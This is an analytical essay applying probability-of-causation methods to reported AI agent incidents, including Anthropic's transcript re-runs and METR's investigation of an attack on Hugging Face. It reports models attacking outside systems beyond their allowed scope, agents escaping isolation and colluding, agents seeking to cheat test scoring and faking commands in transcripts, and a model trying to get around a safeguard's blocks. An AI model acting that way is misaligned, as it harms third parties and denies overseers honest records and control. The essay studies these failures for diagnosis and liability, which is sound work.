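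Anthropic tested the July explanation most directly by changing the evidence and observing what the models did. The investigators cut off a transcript at a chosen action, edited what the model had just read or added a sentence to its reasoning, and let it continue with fresh random draws. In longer continuations, another Claude model simulated the replies from outside computers. A language model then judged whether the harmful action had still occurred.

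In one set of re-runs, the investigators restarted Mythos 5 from just before it committed to publishing the malicious package. When they added signs that the internet was real, such as genuine security certificates, the model acknowledged in about 88% of re-runs that its target might be real, up from 11%. Yet it acted outside the test environment in about 45% of re-runs with or without these signs. It usually stopped only when the investigators added a line telling it outright that the machine was live on the public internet. With that line, it never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of re-runs it looked for a simulated place to publish it.

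The July account was therefore right that Mythos 5 would have avoided the repository if told plainly that it was real, but wrong to suggest that better evidence would have been enough.

Opus 4.7 had already accepted that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. In the re-runs it acted against the company's website 69% of the time. A registration record for a business several years old hardly changed the rate, which was 67%. A banner in the website's output saying that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and most of the remaining actions were reading pages or data. A note from the operator forbidding access reduced it to zero. So this attack seems to have depended on what the model assumed about permission.

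Anthropic admits that the edits and invented replies can't perfectly reproduce the original environment. It also notes that a re-run starts with the model's earlier misbehaviour in its context, so the model may partly be continuing a pattern. The language models that graded the results can make mistakes too, so Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single rate.

It also says that it trusts the models' reasoning and their answers to questions more than the re-runs, because researchers have more experience with those methods. This is surprising, since trusting the reasoning led it to a wrong conclusion in July. Unlike the models' answers, re-runs don't depend on the models' honesty. When the investigators told Mythos 5 that operators would not read its answer, it admitted possible harm 27% of the time instead of 13%.

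### The probability of causation

The re-runs show what tends to happen from a given point. Whether a particular piece of evidence caused the original run's outcome is a question about the causes of effects. *The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017) explains how far rates can answer such questions.

Their example is Ann, who took aspirin for a headache and recovered. In a large trial with people like her, 30% recovered with aspirin and 12% without it. The probability of causation is the probability that she would not have recovered without the aspirin, given that she took it and did recover. Let p be the rate of the outcome when the suspected cause is present, and q the rate when it is absent. Then

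the larger of 0 and 1 − q/p ≤ probability of causation ≤ the smaller of 1 and (1 − q)/p

The limits come from the same kind of table as in the drug dispute, with one number left free. For Ann, the lower limit is 1 − 0.12/0.30, or 0.6. The upper limit is 1, because 0.88/0.30 is more than 1. The probability that the aspirin cured her could therefore be anything from 0.6 to 1, which makes it more likely than not that it did.

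When p is more than twice q, the probability of causation is above one half, and experts in court often rely on this rule. But a smaller ratio doesn't mean the probability is below one half. If 20% had recovered without aspirin, the ratio would be 1.5, and the probability could be anything from 0.33 to 1.

The formula needs assumptions that Dawid and colleagues call highly restrictive. The people in the trial must be like Ann in every way that the person doing the calculation knows about, and her taking aspirin must give that person no further information about how she would respond to it. This is reasonable when Ann does the calculation, because she knows how bad her headache is. But an onlooker may infer from her taking aspirin that the headache was severe, and then the trial's rates are no longer right for her. Jin Tian and Pearl showed in 2000 that you can still get limits in that case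 by adding data on people who chose for themselves, as in the drug survey.

Someone must also specify what Ann would have done instead. She might have taken nothing, three aspirins or a different painkiller, and each alternative changes the question. The calculation also relies on potential outcomes, which Dawid accepts for questions about the causes of effects.

Edited transcripts meet the first two conditions better than a drug trial can, because every re-run uses the same model and the same text up to the cut, and the investigator decides what to change. The invented replies are the weak point, because choosing the alternative is as difficult as it is for Ann.

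### The formula applied to the re-runs

Anthropic published rates but no probabilities of causation. The last column of the next table comes from putting those rates into the formula as though they were exact.

| What happened | Suspected cause | p | q | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The internal model stood down** | its target looked real, not fictitious | 5.5% | 0% | 1 |
| **Mythos 5 carried on** | it had no reminder of the task's scope just before | 100% | 10% | 0.90 |
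| **Opus 4.7 acted against the website** | it had no note from the operator forbidding access | 69% | 0% | 1 |
| **Opus 4.7 acted against the website** | it saw no banner forbidding access | 69% | 23% | 0.67 to 1 |
| **Opus 4.7 acted against the website** | it saw no registration record | 69% | 67% | 0.03 to 0.48 |
| **Mythos 5 acted outside the test environment** | it saw no added signs that the internet was real | 45% | 45% | 0 to 1 |

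The upper and lower limits meet when q is 0 or p is 1. If the internal model never stands down when the target looks fictitious, then whenever it stands down from a real-looking target, it must do so because the target looks real. If Mythos 5 always carries on without a reminder, the only remaining quantity is how often a reminder would have stopped it, which is 90% of the time.

The probability that Mythos 5 carried on because the reminder was missing is 0.90 only for a reminder immediately before the action. With one turn between the reminder and the action, the model stopped in 55% of re-runs, with two turns in 45%, and with three in 40%. The probability falls accordingly, to 0.40 with three turns. Anthropic suspects that the model's own continued activity overrides the instruction.

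In July Anthropic wrote that Claude probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in scope. The re-runs don't test this, because a sentence in the opening prompt would have come before the model made any plans. It would also have been dozens of actions back by the time the model reached the internet, and Mythos 5 forgot or ignored a reminder much sooner than that. Anthropic would have to rerun the whole exercise from the beginning with a clearer prompt to test the claim.

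In the last row the average effect is zero. As with the drug that left the death rate unchanged, the signs may have made no difference to any run, or they may have stopped every run that would otherwise have gone ahead and caused just as many others to go ahead. The second possibility seems far-fetched. If signs of reality never encourage an attack, equal rates imply a probability of causation of 0, but the rates don't establish that assumption about the model. The probability that this run would have turned out differently is 0.55 with fresh random draws and no other link between the runs, but it could be 0 with shared draws.

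The limits are narrower when the model acts in most re-runs. At an earlier cut, Mythos 5 acted outside the test environment in roughly 74% to 89% of re-runs, again with no clear effect from the signs. If the true rate was 80% with or without the signs, the probability that adding them would have stopped a model that acted without them is at most 0.2/0.8, or 0.25.

### How much a zero can prove

A probability of 1 for the stand-down depends on the zero being the exact true rate. Anthropic doesn't report how many re-runs it made, but the 5.5% could come from as few as 55, with three stand-downs. The next table covers different numbers of re-runs in each condition. Its third column gives the highest true rate consistent with seeing no stand-downs, at the usual 95% level.

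| Re-runs in each condition | Stand-downs when the target looked real | Highest rate consistent with zero | Lower limit on the probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **55** | 3 | 5.3% | 0.03 |
| **200** | 11 | 1.5% | 0.73 |
| **1,000** | 55 | 0.3% | 0.95 |

The evidence from 55 re-runs would be too weak to show that the target's real appearance made any difference. The evidence from 200 would be fairly good, though the 5.5% figure is uncertain too. If the true rate were 3%, the lower limit would drop from 0.73 to 0.5.

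A zero is more convincing when the outcome is otherwise common. The percentages for Opus 4.7 are consistent with 48 re-runs in each condition, although Anthropic doesn't confirm this number. With 48 re-runs, no attacks after the operator's note would be consistent with a true rate of up to 6%. Even at that rate, the lower limit would be 1 − 0.06/0.69, or about 0.91.

### A stand-down that seldom happens again

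Suppose the zero is exact and Anthropic re-runs the internal model 1,000 times from the point where it recognised a real company. The model stands down within ten actions in about 55 runs, each time because the target looks real. In the other 945 or so, it sees the same evidence and keeps going. The evidence fully explains the stand-down that happened, but someone who predicted that the model would stand down when it met a real company would usually be wrong.

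The July account made this mistake by treating the stand-down as a sign of how the model behaves. It cautioned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison, but still described their pattern as consistent with better behaviour from more advanced models. Anthropic now says the stand-down may have been luck.

Anthropic also points out that ten actions is a short time. If each further set of ten gave the model an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would be more likely than not to stop within 130 actions. If whatever kept it going in the first ten also kept it going afterwards, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth, but it could find out with longer re-runs, because this is a question about what the model will do.

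In other edits, the investigators inserted a statement into the model's reasoning. The model stood down every time after a statement that the situation was real, and never after a statement that the internet was simulated. This suggests that it was willing to leave real companies alone but rarely concluded that it was attacking one. These results need some caution because inserting any text may have an effect. Even after a neutral statement, the model stood down in 14% of re-runs, compared with 5.5% when nothing was added.

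Newer models don't all do better when started from the same point. Claude Mythos 5.1 stood down in about 14% of re-runs and Claude Opus 5 in none. But Opus 5 held back every time at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to publishing its package. A developer who wants to know how a model will behave has to test it in many situations rather than rely on the explanation of one good decision.

### What a repair needs

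To prevent further attacks, Anthropic has to know which changes make them less likely, but not what caused any past attack. It searched Mythos 5's training for the origin of the model's biased reasoning and found no single root cause, but it found a change that helps.

The change added training tasks that teach a model to accept limits, for example by making a task impossible and rewarding the model only if it stops. Anthropic took a half-trained version of Mythos 5, which averaged 5.2 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning where 1 is best, and trained it further with more of these tasks. Its score improved to 2.8, while Mythos 5 itself finished at 4.1. Comparing these two final scores compares the results of two available actions, as Dawid recommends.

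Anthropic has also tested its models in simulated exercises like those in the incidents. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The newer models did harm only after correctly concluding that their surroundings were simulated. These results are limited as forecasts because it is harder to measure how often the models would mistake the real internet for a simulation.

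Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with some early tasks of this kind and another without them. It released the second because its staff found it much more usable, and now calls that choice a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. A causal verdict would also require knowing whether the other version would have published the malicious package. Scores in simulations can't settle that, because it concerns a different training run in a different exercise.

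### METR's investigations

Anthropic has agreed to an outside investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR can see transcripts from before and after the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The first agreement runs for eight weeks, and METR doesn't appear to have published its findings yet.

A larger incident took place at OpenAI in July 2026, when agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a hacking test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. Their reasoning suggests that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so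 that they could cheat.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts. They could read the agents' stated reasons but could not test them by re-running the model, as Anthropic did, because they had no access to the internal model that was mainly responsible. OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, attributes only about 5% of the activity to the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol.

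The agreed scope also left out how the behaviour arose in training, how OpenAI could correct it, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. A repair depends on the answers to these questions. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to have the most serious ones investigated more deeply, preferably by independent researchers. The investigators would ask what motives lay behind the misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced those motives.

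Even with access to the model, re-running this incident would be hard because each agent acted on messages from hundreds of others. If an investigator edits one agent's transcript and re-runs only that agent, the re-run leaves out how the others would have responded to its changed behavior. Removing a single agent may also not change the outcome, because another could have made the same discovery an hour later. Backup components inside a language model cause the same problem when a researcher removes a single component.

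Some agents had learned to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another, and about 7% of the transcripts contained such substitutions. The substitutions that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests, and the agents saw only the outputs shown in the transcripts. A re-run would therefore start from the text the agent had read, but someone relying on the transcript could be wrong about what the agent had done.

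### What liability needs

In 2014 the law professor David Faigman, the statistician Stephen Fienberg and Dawid argued that scientists mostly study the effects of causes, while courts often have to decide the causes of effects. Expert evidence usually describes groups, but a claimant has to prove something about her own case.

Suppose the company that Opus 4.7 attacked sues over its altered records. One part of causation is easy to establish without a re-run. If the test environment had been cut off from the internet, the model couldn't have reached the company, so q is zero and the probability of causation is 1. Anthropic itself believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

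The company might also argue that a careful operator would have forbidden attacks on outside systems. The operator's note in the re-runs stopped the model completely, which seems to support this. But the investigators inserted the note just as the model was about to attack the company, more than 1,800 actions into the run, when nobody was watching. A court would want to compare what happened with what a careful operator would actually have done, such as writing a clear prompt at the start or stopping the run when it reached the internet.

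Each of these failures may have a probability of causation close to 1, so the probabilities can add up to more than 1. Dawid and colleagues make this point about a smoker with lung cancer who has also lived beside a polluted road. His smoking and the pollution can both be causes of his illness, and the probabilities don't measure how much each contributed. Likewise, a court couldn't work out from the probabilities for these failures how to divide the damages between Anthropic and Irregular.

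Claims about missing safeguards are sometimes easier to check, because a monitor can be run on the recorded actions. Anthropic found that the safeguard that blocks dangerous actions in its coding tool would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal model's. A separate monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it relied on the model's reasoning that nothing was real. When the reasoning was removed, it flagged about 50%.

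These results show almost exactly which action a safeguard would have blocked first, but what the model would have done next is again uncertain. In a few re-runs, Mythos 5 often tried to get around the block and was blocked again. A company that blames its losses on a missing safeguard needs to establish the whole sequence of actions, since one blocked action doesn't prove that the attack would have failed.

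Suppose a state sues OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Whether the attack was foreseeable depends on the forecasts OpenAI could have made before July, so the decision-theoretic view suits the court well on this point. Wijk and colleagues mention that, by OpenAI's account, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. That would matter a great deal if OpenAI knew it at the time.

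Whether the attack was a *result* of the inadequate safeguards is a counterfactual question, and the answer depends on which better safeguards the state compares them with. Working isolation would have kept the agents from reaching Hugging Face. To decide whether better monitoring would have prevented the attack, the court would need to know when an alarm would have sounded and how OpenAI's staff would have responded. If the state wants the court to order new safeguards, the court also needs to predict how well they would work, and it can't do that just from knowing what caused the July attack.

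Both sides would need evidence that outsiders rarely see. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) criticises existing incident reports for relying largely on public information, which leaves out details such as an agent's reasoning and browsing history. A developer can fix its next model without keeping the old one, as long as it can test the new one, but a claimant who wants to show what the old model would have done needs the original transcript, the settings and a working copy of that model.
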